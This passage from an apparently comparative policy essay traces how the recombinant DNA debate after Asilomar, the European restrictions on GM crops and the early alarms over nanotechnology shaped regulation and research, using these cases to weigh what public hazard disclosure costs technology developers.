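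Other places followed, and *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) lists rules in Berkeley and Emeryville in California, Amherst and Waltham in Massachusetts, and Princeton in New Jersey. Cambridge Day counts eight cities besides Cambridge. Ann Arbor debated rules but adopted none. Maryland and New York passed state laws, New York after its governor vetoed an earlier bill. None of these places is known for driving the research out. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in Cambridge, and the chair of the city's biosafety committee says that clear local rules helped attract the first of them. He has an interest in saying so, and being close to Harvard and MIT must have mattered at least as much.

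### Sixteen measures in Congress and no law

Senator Edward Kennedy complained after Asilomar that the scientists had been making public policy in private. His first bill, to create a commission that would study new science, passed the Senate in May 1976 but not the House of Representatives. Tougher proposals came after the NIH guidelines. Spivak and colleagues list 16 measures on recombinant DNA in the Congress of 1977 and 1978, which they count as 14 distinct bills, and none became law.

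Some of the proposals were harsh. Representative Richard Ottinger wanted fines of up to $50,000 and prison terms for breaking the NIH guidelines. Kennedy's 1977 bill would have set up a national commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Six of the commission's 11 members would have come from outside biology, though Fields notes in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that they could have been doctors or physicists.

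In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, Burke Zimmerman, a congressional aide who helped write the House bills, gave his account of why the 1977 proposals stalled. He said the safety standards were never in dispute, since everyone involved meant to use NIH's, but the administrative details drew so many amendments that the bills lost momentum in committee. He also thought the most vocal scientists had misunderstood administrative law and mistaken routine enforcement powers for repression, though he was hardly neutral about critics of legislation he had helped write.

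The worst quarrel was over whether a federal law should override stricter local rules. Harvard, still resentful of the Cambridge moratorium, insisted that it should, while Kennedy wanted towns to keep the right to set stricter rules. Chira's *Red Tape and DNA* describes how Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. Harvard dropped its support for one House bill when an amendment weakened the override. Universities thus opposed some bills because they restricted research too much and others because they let cities do so. A federal law that overrode local rules without restricting research too much would have suited Harvard well.

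Individual scientists lobbied too. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, found it ironic that several people who had first warned of the hazards were now trying to prevent the strictest provisions, because new findings had convinced them that the work was safe. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that researchers could not accidentally turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ. By February 1978 Berg could count more than 250 studies with no sign of harm.

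The best-known safety test came too late to explain why the bills failed. NIH researchers put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli*, then gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. The bacteria did not infect the mice. But the guidelines allowed this experiment only in a P4 laboratory, which delayed it, and the main results did not appear until 1979. Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH from July 1975, writes in his memoir that the Asilomar rules hindered attempts to find out how large the risks were.

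Berg gives a more cynical explanation in an interview that Grace quotes. He says money ended the talk of prohibition, specifically the founding of the biotechnology company Genentech and its first sale of shares. The dates don't fit this well. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, before most of the bills existed, and it first sold shares in October 1980, two years after the bills had failed. Kennedy's enthusiasm was already fading when the company announced in September 1978 that bacteria had made human insulin. The prospect of an industry may still have swayed some members of Congress, and it would have made any later attempt at a ban harder.

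By early 1978, the bill with the best chance of passing was a mild one that would have applied the NIH guidelines to everyone for two years, with civil fines of $5,000. Fredrickson personally endorsed it. Most researchers already had to follow the guidelines to keep their grants. When this bill also failed, the restrictions on scientists with NIH money did not change, and the main effect was that companies still had no legal obligation to follow the guidelines.

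### What the limits cost

The worldwide moratorium lasted about seven months and covered two types of experiment. The Cambridge moratorium also lasted about seven months, counting to the vote that ended it, and covered two universities. The NIH guidelines slowed research more, since they applied to most of the country for years. In March 1977 Berg told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that work under them went at "a crawling pace". Watson remembered a delay of a couple of years during which he thought about regulations instead of science.

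The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on NIH's recombinant DNA committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee set the field back by two or three years at most. This is an informed guess by someone who believed in the system. Nobody has a firm figure, because that would require knowing which experiments people would have done without the rules.

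A few losses are easier to identify. In the spring of 1977 researchers at the University of California made a discovery that a Harvard laboratory said it could have pursued if not for the Cambridge moratorium. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took a team to Porton Down, a British military research site, to try to clone the human insulin gene in a P4 laboratory, but the attempt failed because of contamination. Genentech avoided the strictest requirements by building its insulin genes chemically, and succeeded first. The rules delayed or diverted these teams, but the research was still done. There is little sign that researchers moved abroad in large numbers, perhaps because other industrialised countries had similar rules and relaxed them at about the same time.

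The dispute also took up people's time and damaged friendships. Fredrickson estimated that he spent at least half his working time on recombinant DNA from 1976 to 1978. Time magazine reported that old colleagues had stopped speaking to each other.

NIH loosened the guidelines at the end of 1978, especially for work with *E. coli*. In January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of precaution. By then it was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects. Distillations says that the guidelines stopped being mandatory in 1981, but Walters, who was there, says that NIH considered making them voluntary and instead relaxed them further and kept the committee. By about 1982 local institutions handled the little oversight that remained.

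NIH could have relaxed the 1976 guidelines sooner. Walters blames the delay on the lack of a clear procedure for revising them, which made any proposed change look like a breach. He adds that the threat of legislation may have slowed NIH's revisions. If so, the bills delayed research even though none passed.

### Regret and a later defence

Watson turned against the moratorium almost at once. He called himself a "jackass" for signing the letter, and later described the moratorium as "a silly emotional response which we as scientists should all be ashamed of". Berg was more torn. In 1977 he wrote to a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous" for him and many of his colleagues. That March the journalist Jim Lehrer asked him on television whether he regretted raising the question. Berg said it had been right at the time, but he didn't know what he would do if he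 had to choose again. When pressed, he said he had had second thoughts.

Some scientists concluded that speaking openly about hazards backfires, as developers who fear disclosure still do. Grace quotes a US science official, Paul Chapin, who said many scientists had become so embittered that they swore never to take such an open position again. Another official recalled Maxine Singer saying she would not touch a public policy issue for 100 years.

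The same people spoke differently about the episode once the rules had gone. In 1995 Berg and Singer wrote that scientists had benefited in the long run from being forthright and had avoided restrictive national legislation. In 2004 Berg put public trust first among the gains, and said scientists had earned it because those warning of the danger had the most to lose from a halt. Baltimore agrees that things would have been much worse otherwise. All three had organised Asilomar and knew by then that things had turned out well, so their later view needs checking against what happened.

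The evidence on whether openness built public trust is mixed. The scientists' candour did not win over Cambridge residents in 1976, and an activist group, Science for the People, sued NIH over its guidelines. Fredrickson, who had to deal with the consequences, writes that many critics became less tolerant when the public learned what dangers the scientists had discussed at Asilomar. He describes more than five years of recriminations before relations recovered. Any trust that openness won came slowly and depended heavily on the absence of accidents.

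The timing of legislative activity counts against the simplest version of Berg's claim. Congress became much more active after the scientists published their warnings and NIH issued its guidelines, and Spivak and colleagues think the guidelines probably prompted the increase. The disclosure almost certainly led politicians to take up the subject earlier.

Openness also gave politicians rules to adopt. Cambridge's review board and the drafters in Congress all started from the NIH guidelines, which scientists had written and could revise. Without them, politicians facing the same public anger in 1976 would have had to write their own rules, and a ban is the easiest rule to write. A statute would also have been harder to relax than the guidelines. Openness probably made politicians more likely to act and reduced the harm they did when they acted. This claim is more modest than Berg's, and the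 record supports it better.

Whether silence would have worked better depends on how long it could have lasted, and it was unlikely to last long. By 1974 hundreds of scientists knew about the technique, students could carry it out, and some of them had serious doubts about it. Several belonged to political groups already campaigning against the misuse of biology. President Nixon had just resigned over the Watergate cover-up, and Sydney Brenner, a British organiser of the Asilomar meeting, remembered that the Americans there were very afraid of seeming to hide something. He warned the meeting that the public would condemn scientists who did nothing and that legislation would follow. He may have exaggerated to win the argument, but nobody at Asilomar had a realistic plan for keeping the hazards secret.

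### The questions Asilomar excluded

Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and the use of the technique in weapons. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whose work Grace draws on heavily, objects that this let a meeting about laboratory accidents substitute for a debate about the whole technology. The conference also left out commercial uses. The guest list included few public health experts and nobody to represent environmental groups. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers there, told the scientists that they were not competent to weigh the risks of their experiments against the benefits, because that was a decision for society.

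Berg and Baltimore attribute Asilomar's success to its narrow agenda. Scientists could agree about containment, and Berg thinks similar efforts on stem cells and GM food failed because moral and political disputes took over. The organisers of a 2015 meeting on editing human embryos nevertheless took Asilomar as their model.

The wider questions left off the agenda still entered the public argument. Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who appeared on television with Berg in 1977, granted that laboratories could take precautions against accidents. But his main fear was the alteration of people's genes, which better containment could not address, and he wanted the technique banned. AI developers who disclose only the hazard they know how to manage may likewise end up arguing with people who are worried about something else.

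The organisers felt they had no influence over weapons, but one of the conference's working groups still urged an international treaty against military uses. After the meeting, Baltimore wrote to the US arms control agency to ask whether the existing ban on biological weapons covered recombinant DNA. Church thinks deliberate misuse was the danger the scientists should have been considering. The laboratory accidents discussed over four days at Asilomar never happened, but after the Soviet Union fell, it emerged that its weapons programme had used recombinant DNA techniques on bacteria and viruses.

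## GM crops in Europe, restricted without a developer's warning

GM crops in Europe met the heaviest restriction of the five technologies, although the companies that made them said there was little to worry about. The European Union (EU) approved no new GM crop between late 1998 and May 2004, and applications for field trials fell by three-quarters in three years. The biologists who invented recombinant DNA, the technique used to make these crops, had warned the public about it and kept most of their freedom to do research.

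### What the companies told the public

Companies did discuss hazards with regulators. A 1990 EU directive required anyone who wanted to grow or sell a GM plant to submit a risk assessment. In the United States, makers of insect-resistant crops accepted that pests could evolve resistance and agreed that farmers should plant some ordinary crops nearby to slow this.

Developers of GM crops talked to the public mostly about benefits. In the summer of 1998 Monsanto, the American company behind the most widely grown GM soya, ran newspaper advertisements in Britain promising more food for a growing world. The advertisements were unusually open in giving contact details for critics such as Greenpeace, but they contained no warning of serious danger. Britain's advertising regulator later upheld complaints that some of the claims were misleading. In October 1998 Monsanto's communications director,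 Phil Angell, told the New York Times Magazine that the company wanted to sell as much biotech food as possible, and that assuring its safety was the job of the US Food and Drug Administration.

It is hard to find any hazard disclosure that the companies published in these years. Robert Shapiro, who ran Monsanto, conceded in October 1999 that people had understandably taken its enthusiasm for condescension or even arrogance. By then European governments had stopped approving new GM crops.

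The public letter that Paul Berg and his colleagues wrote 25 years earlier does not easily explain Europe's restrictions. It concerned microbes in laboratories, and Americans had heard the warning too without later turning against GM crops. A delayed effect is most likely in Germany, where the Green Party campaigned against biotechnology in the 1980s and parliament passed a gene law in 1990. Yet Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2001), in *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*, found that the German debate of the late 1990s was calmer than the British or French one, partly because Germans had already been arguing for ten years.

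### BSE and the unlabelled soya

In March 1996 British ministers told parliament that BSE, or "mad cow disease", had probably killed people who ate infected beef. They had spent years assuring the public that beef was safe. An official inquiry concluded in 2000 that the public felt betrayed and had less confidence in what the government said about risk.

Two weeks after the announcement, the European Commission authorised imports of Monsanto's soya, which was genetically modified to survive the company's own weedkiller. The first shipments reached Europe in November, mixed with ordinary beans. Soya goes into many processed foods, so shoppers could not recognise or avoid the GM kind. Greenpeace asked why nobody had given them a choice. The French newspaper *Libération* linked the soya to mad cow disease with the front-page headline "Beware of mad soya!"

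Researchers at INRA, France's public agricultural research institute, also thought the timing mattered. Their report, summarised in Times Higher Education's *Getting to the root of European opposition to GMOs* (2003), attributed the opposition to fears about food safety and a deepening distrust of agribusiness.

BSE can't be the whole explanation, though. Britain had by far the worst epidemic, yet as late as October 1998 Marris and colleagues saw little sign of a widespread debate there about GM food. Austria and Luxembourg, which had no serious outbreak, banned a GM maize in early 1997.

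That maize, called Bt176, made its own insecticide. In June 1996 France was the only EU country prepared to vote for it, but the Commission approved it that December. Italy joined Austria and Luxembourg in banning it but soon lifted its ban. France refused to let farmers grow the maize. Nine months later a new French government allowed it, but the country's highest administrative court then suspended the permission. Marris and colleagues concluded that contradictory decisions like these did more to start the French controversy than public opinion did. Developers fear the reverse, that alarmed voters will push politicians to act.

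### Pusztai, the monarch butterfly and the supermarkets

In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Scotland, said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his experiments. The potatoes, which were not on sale, carried a snowdrop gene for a protein that deters insects. The institute suspended Pusztai and stopped him from talking to the press.

Pusztai comes closest in this history to a developer who gave a warning, but he was a publicly funded scientist studying how to test GM plants for safety, and the companies selling GM food rejected what he said. The broadcast interested journalists but caused no uproar, and Marris and colleagues describe relative calm when they held focus groups in Britain the following January. The uproar came in February 1999, when an international group of scientists publicly condemned the institute's treatment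 of him at an event organised by Greenpeace. GM food then stayed in the news for months.

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reviewed the experiments in June and found them too flawed to show any harm. By then the dispute was as much about whether someone had silenced a scientist as about his findings. The institute's reaction probably drew more attention to the story than the original interview did, although Greenpeace's skill with the press makes it hard to be sure.

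In May 1999 John Losey and two colleagues at Cornell University published an experiment on monarch butterfly caterpillars in *Nature*. They dusted milkweed leaves, the caterpillars' only food, with pollen from insect-resistant maize. After four days 44% of the caterpillars on those leaves had died, compared with none on leaves with ordinary pollen or no pollen. The experiment didn't measure how much pollen caterpillars eat in the wild. Larger field studies in 2001 found a negligible risk to monarch populations from the types of maize most farmers grew. Pollen from one other type, Bt176, was much more toxic, but few farmers planted it and it soon left the American market.

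American regulators responded to the monarch finding by asking for more data, and they left the maize on sale. The European Commission put a pending application for another insect-resistant maize on hold within days. If the finding alone could produce a restriction, it would most likely have done so in the United States, since the monarch is a North American butterfly and the researchers were American.

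British supermarkets moved against GM food faster than any government. By July 1999, after many calls to customer helplines, three large chains had withdrawn GM ingredients first from their own brands and then from every product they stocked. Most of their competitors did the same. Tony Blair, the prime minister, still supported field trials and accused the media of whipping up hysteria. Reports of the foreign withdrawals then led German chains to reject GM food too, although Germans were arguing about it less than the British. The chains lost almost nothing by dropping soya that their customers had never asked for, and any chain that kept it would have been Greenpeace's next target.

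Activists also attacked the research directly. In France, groups that included the farmer José Bové tore up trial plots. Most of those plots belonged to public scientists and were officially meant to assess the risks of GM crops, so the protesters destroyed some of the evidence that might have settled the question. *“Interactive Technology Assessment” and Beyond* describes an INRA trial of GM grapevines that 65 activists uprooted in August 2010, even though a local committee that included opponents of GM crops had helped to guide it.

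### The halt on approvals

On 25 June 1999 ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would suspend new authorisations until the EU had stricter law on the safety, labelling and traceability of GM products. The five countries had 30 of the 87 votes in the EU's council of ministers, and 26 were enough to block a decision. The Commission could legally approve a crop when ministers were deadlocked, as it had done with Bt176, but it stopped using that power. No EU law imposed the halt, so officials called it a de facto moratorium.

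Approvals had already stopped. Marris and colleagues date the last one to April 1998, and the Commission dates it to October of that year. Both dates precede the heavy press coverage of Pusztai and the monarch paper, so those two events did not start the halt, though they may have made it harder to lift. Governments had been arguing over approvals since 1996, and the ministers' demand for labels matches the complaint about unlabelled soya better than it matches any particular danger.

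The halt was plainly backlash, since the companies behind GM crops had neither requested it nor issued a warning, but it had gaps. Companies could still sell foods made from some GM crops if regulators accepted the foods as equivalent to conventional ones. Times Higher Education's *State of play on GMO authorisations under EU law* (2004) reports that the EU had approved 18 GM organisms for various uses by January of that year.

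The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003, and new EU rules on labelling and traceability took effect in April 2004. The Commission ended the halt that May by approving a GM sweetcorn for import as food, again without agreement among ministers. A WTO panel later ruled that the EU had unduly delayed its decisions. Few European farmers took up GM crops even after the halt ended. Since 2015 EU law has let each country ban their cultivation, and more than half soon did.

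### The effect on research

Scientists could still apply to run field trials after the ministers stopped sales, but applications fell. Lheureux and Menrad (2004), in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, counted 1,687 notifications, the documents that researchers must file before planting, from 1991 to early 2002. The annual number dropped by 76% between 1998 and 2001. *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (2003), a *Nature Biotechnology* article reposted by the campaign group GMWatch, gives a peak of 254 in 1998, then 61 in 2001 and an estimated 33 in 2002.

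The United States was handling 900 to 1,100 notifications a year at the time. The totals aren't directly comparable, because American researchers filed every year while a European notification covered 2.6 years on average. But Lheureux and Menrad found no similar decline in the United States, which suggests that the technology itself was still promising.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre also surveyed companies, universities and public institutes in early 2002. The European Commission's *Life Sciences and Biotechnology* (2003) reports that 39% of respondents had cancelled research projects on GM organisms in the four years before the survey, including 61% in the private sector and 23% in the public sector. Respondents mainly blamed unclear regulation and an uncertain market. Public laboratories more often cited a lack of money or doubts about whether the science would work, according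 to the *Nature Biotechnology* article. Joyce Tait, who studied the industry at Edinburgh University, thought politics had also affected the grants, because the Commission was reluctant to propose GM research that the European Parliament would have to approve.

The survey is weaker evidence than the field-trial count. Laboratories often cancel projects, and nobody had asked the same question before 1998 or outside Europe, so there is no normal cancellation rate to compare with. Companies that wanted the halt lifted also had a reason to blame it for cancelled projects. CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* reports that only about 22% of respondents named legal uncertainty as their main reason for cancelling.

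It is even harder to separate the effect of the halt from that of the collapse in demand. Lheureux and Menrad attribute the fall in trials mainly to the halt, but they also mention public rejection of GM products. Once supermarkets had removed these products from their shelves, companies had little reason to test a GM food crop in Europe, even if ministers might approve it. Large companies had filed 65% of the notifications, so their commercial decisions largely determined the total number.

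Large companies moved trials out of Europe, while small ones tended to give up on GM plants. About 11% of European laboratory projects involved health-related compounds, but from 1991 to 2001 researchers notified authorities of only 16 field trials in the EU of crops that make medicines. US authorities issued 198 permits or acknowledgements for such crops over a slightly longer period.

The controversy also led to some research. The British government and the industry agreed to delay commercial planting while scientists compared wildlife in GM and conventional crops on about 200 fields. In 2003 the scientists reported fewer weeds and insects in GM beet and oilseed rape than in the conventional crops, and more in GM maize. They traced the differences to the weedkillers farmers used. Company advertising had not prepared people for the environmental harm in the beet and rape fields.

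### Tomato paste and the United States

A GM food with a clear label had already sold well in Britain. In February 1996 the supermarket chains Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling a purée made from tomatoes that the British company Zeneca had modified. The cans were labelled as containing genetically modified tomatoes. Shoppers bought about 1.8 million of them, and sales continued through the BSE crisis and the arrival of the soya.

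The purée's success does not show that openness would have saved the soya too. The purée was also cheaper than its rivals, and shoppers who disliked the idea could pick up the can next to it. More importantly, the label described how the food was made and carried no warning of danger, so the purée's success is evidence for telling people what they are buying and hardly bears on admitting a hazard. Openness did not protect the purée for long either, as sales fell once the wider controversy took off and both chains dropped it in 1999.

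In the United States, GM soya grew from about 7% of the soya area in 1996 to more than half by 2000. American companies were as reassuring at home as in Europe, and no law required labels on GM food. Americans kept eating it even after an unapproved GM maize turned up in taco shells in 2000. Reassuring the public and saying little about hazards therefore worked well for the companies in the largest market.

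The most important differences between the United States and the EU were probably institutional. American agencies could approve a crop without asking the states, while in the EU a few governments could hold up a decision for every member. Americans also hadn't been through a scandal like BSE, which made Europeans doubt their food regulators. Neither difference had anything to do with what developers disclosed.

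### What citizens objected to

From 1998 to 2000, the Commission-funded PABE project held 55 focus groups in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. In a summary of the study, Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2002) report that participants kept asking why anyone needed GM crops, who would benefit, who had made the decision, why nobody had told them before the products arrived, and who would be responsible if something went wrong. Most knew little about genetics, but their worries didn't depend on mistakes about it.

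Participants did not demand absolute safety. They assumed that scientists could not predict every effect of a new technology, and they distrusted officials who denied being uncertain. They often cited BSE as a typical example of how institutions behave. Many thought the companies had slipped GM ingredients into ordinary food because they had something to hide. They also disliked the claim that GM crops would feed the world, which they saw as marketing.

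These findings suggest that more candour would have removed one grievance but might not have won people over. When participants accepted that the long-term effects were uncertain, they asked whether the purpose was important enough to justify the risk, and they often concluded that Europe already had plenty of food. Brian Wynne, who led the project, said in Times Higher Education's *EU study uncovers myths about public attitudes to biotechnology* (2002) that most people doubted the benefits could justify even a remote chance of long-term harm. A developer who admits a risk therefore also needs to offer a benefit that the public cares about. *Biotechnology and the European public* reports survey results consistent with this, with opposition to GM food having grown by November 1999 while support for medical biotechnology held up.

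Others think campaigners and commercial interests produced the restrictions, and that citizens' objections were secondary. The economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman argued in 2004 that European pesticide makers had reason to welcome strict rules, because GM seeds threatened their sales and American companies were ahead in developing them. European farmers also gained when regulation kept out cheap American maize. The British environmentalist Mark Lynas, who used to destroy GM trials, apologised in 2013 for helping to start the movement against GM crops, which he now considered safe and useful.

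PABE supports this view, perhaps more than its researchers intended. They found that opinions were nearly the same in all five countries and changed little after the controversy broke out in Britain. Spaniards raised the same doubts as the French, yet Spain had little public debate and its farmers were growing about 25,000 hectares of GM maize in the early 2000s. If opinions were so similar, something else must explain why only some countries had a crisis, and the obvious candidates are campaign groups, newspapers and governments.

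Campaigners still needed a grievance that shoppers recognised. When Greenpeace tried to block soya shipments in 1996, most of the British public didn't notice, and its campaign succeeded in Britain only after the Pusztai affair. Distrust and unlabelled food provided that grievance, and the EU's voting rules let a few governments turn it into a halt. The commercial explanation is less convincing, because several of the companies the halt hurt were European, including Zeneca and Bt176's Swiss owner, Novartis. It better explains why the halt lasted so long.

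Public opinion alone doesn't explain the length of the EU's pause in approving GM crops. Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* (2003) reports that support for GM crops fell between 1996 and 1999 in every EU country except Spain and Austria. By 2002 support had risen again in most countries and stabilised in France and Germany, although most Europeans still did not support GM food. Approvals did not resume until 2004.

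### The rules for gene-edited plants

In 2001 this dispute led the EU to tighten its rules on releasing GM organisms. Gene editing barely existed then, but in July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice decided that the rules also cover plants made by this and other newer methods, even when the genetic change could have arisen naturally. A European Commission study concluded in 2021 that the rules no longer suited such plants, partly because laboratories often can't tell an edited plant from a conventionally bred one.

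In June 2026 the EU adopted a replacement, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), which divides the plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have occurred naturally or come from conventional breeding, within limits on the number and size of the changes. Once the authorities confirm that a plant qualifies, it is exempt from the GM rules, so researchers will be able to run a field trial without the full procedure. Category 2 covers the other edited plants, which remain under GM law.

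The new regulation leaves plants with genes from species they could not be crossed with under the old rules. It also excludes edited plants from category 1 if they tolerate weedkillers or make a known insecticide, however small the genetic change. Those were the two main traits of the GM crops Europeans argued about in the 1990s. The regulation's stated reasons are that farmers may use more weedkiller and that insecticidal plants may harm pollinators.

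The European Commission says the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, a European scientist who wants to test gene-edited wheat outdoors must follow the 2001 GM rules.

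## Nanotechnology, where alarm did not become restriction

In the early 2000s many nanotechnologists expected their field to be restricted, as GM crops had been in Europe. One of the field's founders had described how the technology could destroy life on Earth, a bestselling novel had imagined something similar, and campaigners wanted a moratorium. But no government halted the research, and the United States increased its spending on it every year from 2001 to 2010.

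### Grey goo and the call for a moratorium

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler did more than anyone else to popularise nanotechnology, and also gave the most frightening warning about it. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) proposed "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build products atom by atom. Making anything large would take enormous numbers of them, so Drexler wanted them to copy themselves. He warned that if such machines escaped and could feed on living things, they might outcompete plants and bacteria and consume the biosphere within days. This became known as the grey goo problem.

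Drexler's warning counts as an early disclosure because he was urging people to develop the technology, although nobody had yet built an assembler. The warning had little visible effect on the public for more than a decade. In *Narratives for Nanotech*, Toumey (2005) still found practically no history of public awareness of nanotechnology in the United States, let alone public reaction.

The louder warnings came from others, including Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who argued in a 2000 *Wired* essay that researchers should give up some lines of work altogether. According to Fisher and Mahajan's *Contradictory intent?* (2006), his two main fears about nanotechnology were that it would lead to artificial intelligence superior to our own and that tiny self-copying robots would outcompete humans for natural resources. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) then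 described swarms of nanorobots hunting people.

The ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation that had campaigned against GM crops, was more worried about particles than robots. It suggested that nanotechnology could be the next asbestos and called for a moratorium on making new nanomaterials commercially. *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (Congressional Research Service, 2015) records that at least one campaign group also wanted research to stop. ETC's work may have influenced Prince Charles, whose reported concerns put grey goo in the British newspapers in April 2003. The following year he wrote that he had never used the phrase and did not believe in the scenario.

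### More money and a few reporting rules

In April 2003 a US House committee held the first congressional hearing on nanotechnology's effects on society. Semiconductor Digest (2003) reports that Vicki Colvin, who directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, brought up *Prey* in her testimony. The political scientist Langdon Winner proposed panels of ordinary citizens to consider the social and ethical questions, according to NetFuture, a newsletter he wrote for.

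Congress passed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) that November, by 405 votes to 19 in the House and unanimously in the Senate, and President Bush signed it on 3 December. The act authorised about $3.7 billion for research over four years. It also took up some of the warnings, but nothing in it stopped or delayed an experiment. It required research centres to address ethical and environmental concerns, and the government to hold regular public discussions, with citizens' panels as one option. It also ordered a study of whether self-replicating machines needed standards or guidelines, and mentioned artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity".

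Fisher and Mahajan think the act contradicts itself, because it directs agencies both to speed products to market and to let social concerns influence the research. They also report that the House committee rejected an amendment that would have reserved 5% of the money for research on ethical and social questions, which suggests that getting products to market mattered more.

Federal spending on nanotechnology rose steeply after the warnings of 2000 to 2003. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service and, from 2024 on, from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). Agencies did not report safety research separately before 2007, and their recent reports include it in a broader category.

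| Fiscal year | Total ($ millions) | Health and safety research ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 464 | |
| 2002 | 697 | |
| 2003 | 760 | |
| 2004 | 989 | |
| 2005 | 1,200 | |
| 2006 | 1,351 | |
| 2007 | 1,424 | 48 |
| 2008 | 1,555 | 68 |
| 2009 (without stimulus money) | 1,702 | 75 |
| 2010 | 1,913 | 90 |
| 2011 | 1,847 | 88 |
| 2012 | 1,857 | 110 |
| 2013 | 1,550 | 115 |
| 2014 | 1,574 | 102 |
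| 2015 (estimate) | 1,488 | 99 |
| 2024 | 2,248 | |
| 2025 (estimate) | 2,122 | |
| 2026 (request) | 1,449 | |

The budget might have grown even faster without the warnings, but they clearly did not make Congress reluctant to fund nanotechnology. The later cuts don't look like a delayed reaction either. The Defense Department accounted for $256 million of the $307 million drop in 2013. The 2026 request would cut nanotechnology funding most for medical research and the National Science Foundation, while raising it for the military. The National Science and Technology Council calls the budget environment austere.

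The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology shortly after the headlines about Prince Charles. Their report, published in July 2004, dismissed grey goo as a distant prospect and found no case for a general moratorium. But it recommended that laboratories and factories treat loose nanoparticles as hazardous and that regulators assess them as new substances. It also recommended that nobody release them to clean up polluted land or water until researchers knew more about the effects, a limit that covered only one use.

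The binding rules that followed mostly required people to report what they were doing. In December 2006 Berkeley, California, became the first American city to regulate nanomaterials. It required businesses that made or used manufactured nanoparticles to disclose what they knew about the particles' toxicity and how they would handle them safely. Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had halted some recombinant DNA research 30 years earlier, considered a similar ordinance, but its public health department advised against one in 2008. In 2013 France introduced a compulsory national register for anyone who produced, imported or distributed at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year. A committee of the European Parliament backed a moratorium on nanomaterials in food in 2014, but the proposal applied to products on sale rather than research.

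### A public that had barely heard of it

In 2009 Terre Satterfield and colleagues pooled 22 surveys of public opinion on nanotechnology from North America, Europe and Japan. Three times as many people thought the benefits outweighed the risks as thought the opposite. About 44% weren't sure, and roughly half said they knew nothing about the subject. Pacific Standard's *The Public Will Walk With Nanotech* quotes the study's finding that people more familiar with nanotechnology tended to view it more positively.

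The surveys began only in 2002, so they can't show whether opinion worsened after Joy's essay. They also don't rule out that people were calm only because they had never thought about nanotechnology. Harthorn (2018), who worked on the pooled study, reports that acceptance remained stable but was conditional. She adds that people hardly distinguished between nanomaterials, so a scandal over one could turn people against the rest.

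Scientists were more worried than the public about some of the risks. Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, put identically worded questions to 1,015 American adults and 363 of the country's most cited nanotechnology researchers. The percentages below are the shares who expected each harm. The pollution figures come from University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech’s health, environment impacts worry scientists*, and the rest come from Mody (2008), *The larger world of nano*.

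| Possible harm | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| New health problems | 30% | 20% |
| More pollution | 20% | 15% |
| Loss of privacy | 30% | 44% |
| An arms race | 15% | 33% |
| Loss of American jobs | 6% | 38% |

Scientists had usually seen less danger in nuclear power and GM food than the public did. Scheufele and colleagues suggest that nanotechnology was different because experts and regulators had been debating nanoparticle safety for years with little press coverage. Scheufele said the scientists weren't claiming that there were problems, only that nobody had done the research. The public trusted university and industry scientists more than it trusted regulators or the news media, so it would probably have taken a warning from the scientists more seriously than most.

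Opinion surveys can miss small groups of determined opponents. French activists disrupted a series of official public debates on nanotechnology in 2009 and 2010, and the organisers cancelled some of the meetings. In 2011 a parcel bomb from a Mexican group that denounced nanotechnology injured two professors. Neither the disruptions nor the bombing led to restrictions on the research.

### Magic Nano and the nanotube study

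Researchers who studied public opinion often predicted that a single accident would turn people against nanotechnology. Mody writes that many thought the accident had come in 2006, with a German cleaning product called Magic Nano. Within days after it went on sale as an aerosol, about 100 people reported breathing problems, and six went to hospital with fluid in their lungs. The manufacturer withdrew the product, and the ETC Group repeated its call for a moratorium.

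Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment then found that the spray contained no nanoparticles. "Nano" apparently referred to the thin film it left on surfaces. The finding probably helped end the story, but it took weeks, and no large protest or research ban followed in the meantime. The episode is therefore fair evidence that a frightening accident is not enough by itself to cause either, but weaker evidence of how people would react to an injury that nanoparticles had actually caused.

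The second episode involved a real nanomaterial, carbon nanotubes. These hollow carbon fibres are valued for their strength, but some have the long, thin shape that makes asbestos dangerous. In May 2008 Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues reported injecting different kinds into the abdomens of mice, where the lining resembles that of the lungs. Long, straight nanotubes caused inflammation and scarring like that caused by long asbestos fibres, but short or tangled ones did not. The experiment didn't test whether people could inhale enough nanotubes for them to reach the lining of the lungs, or whether the damage would become cancer.

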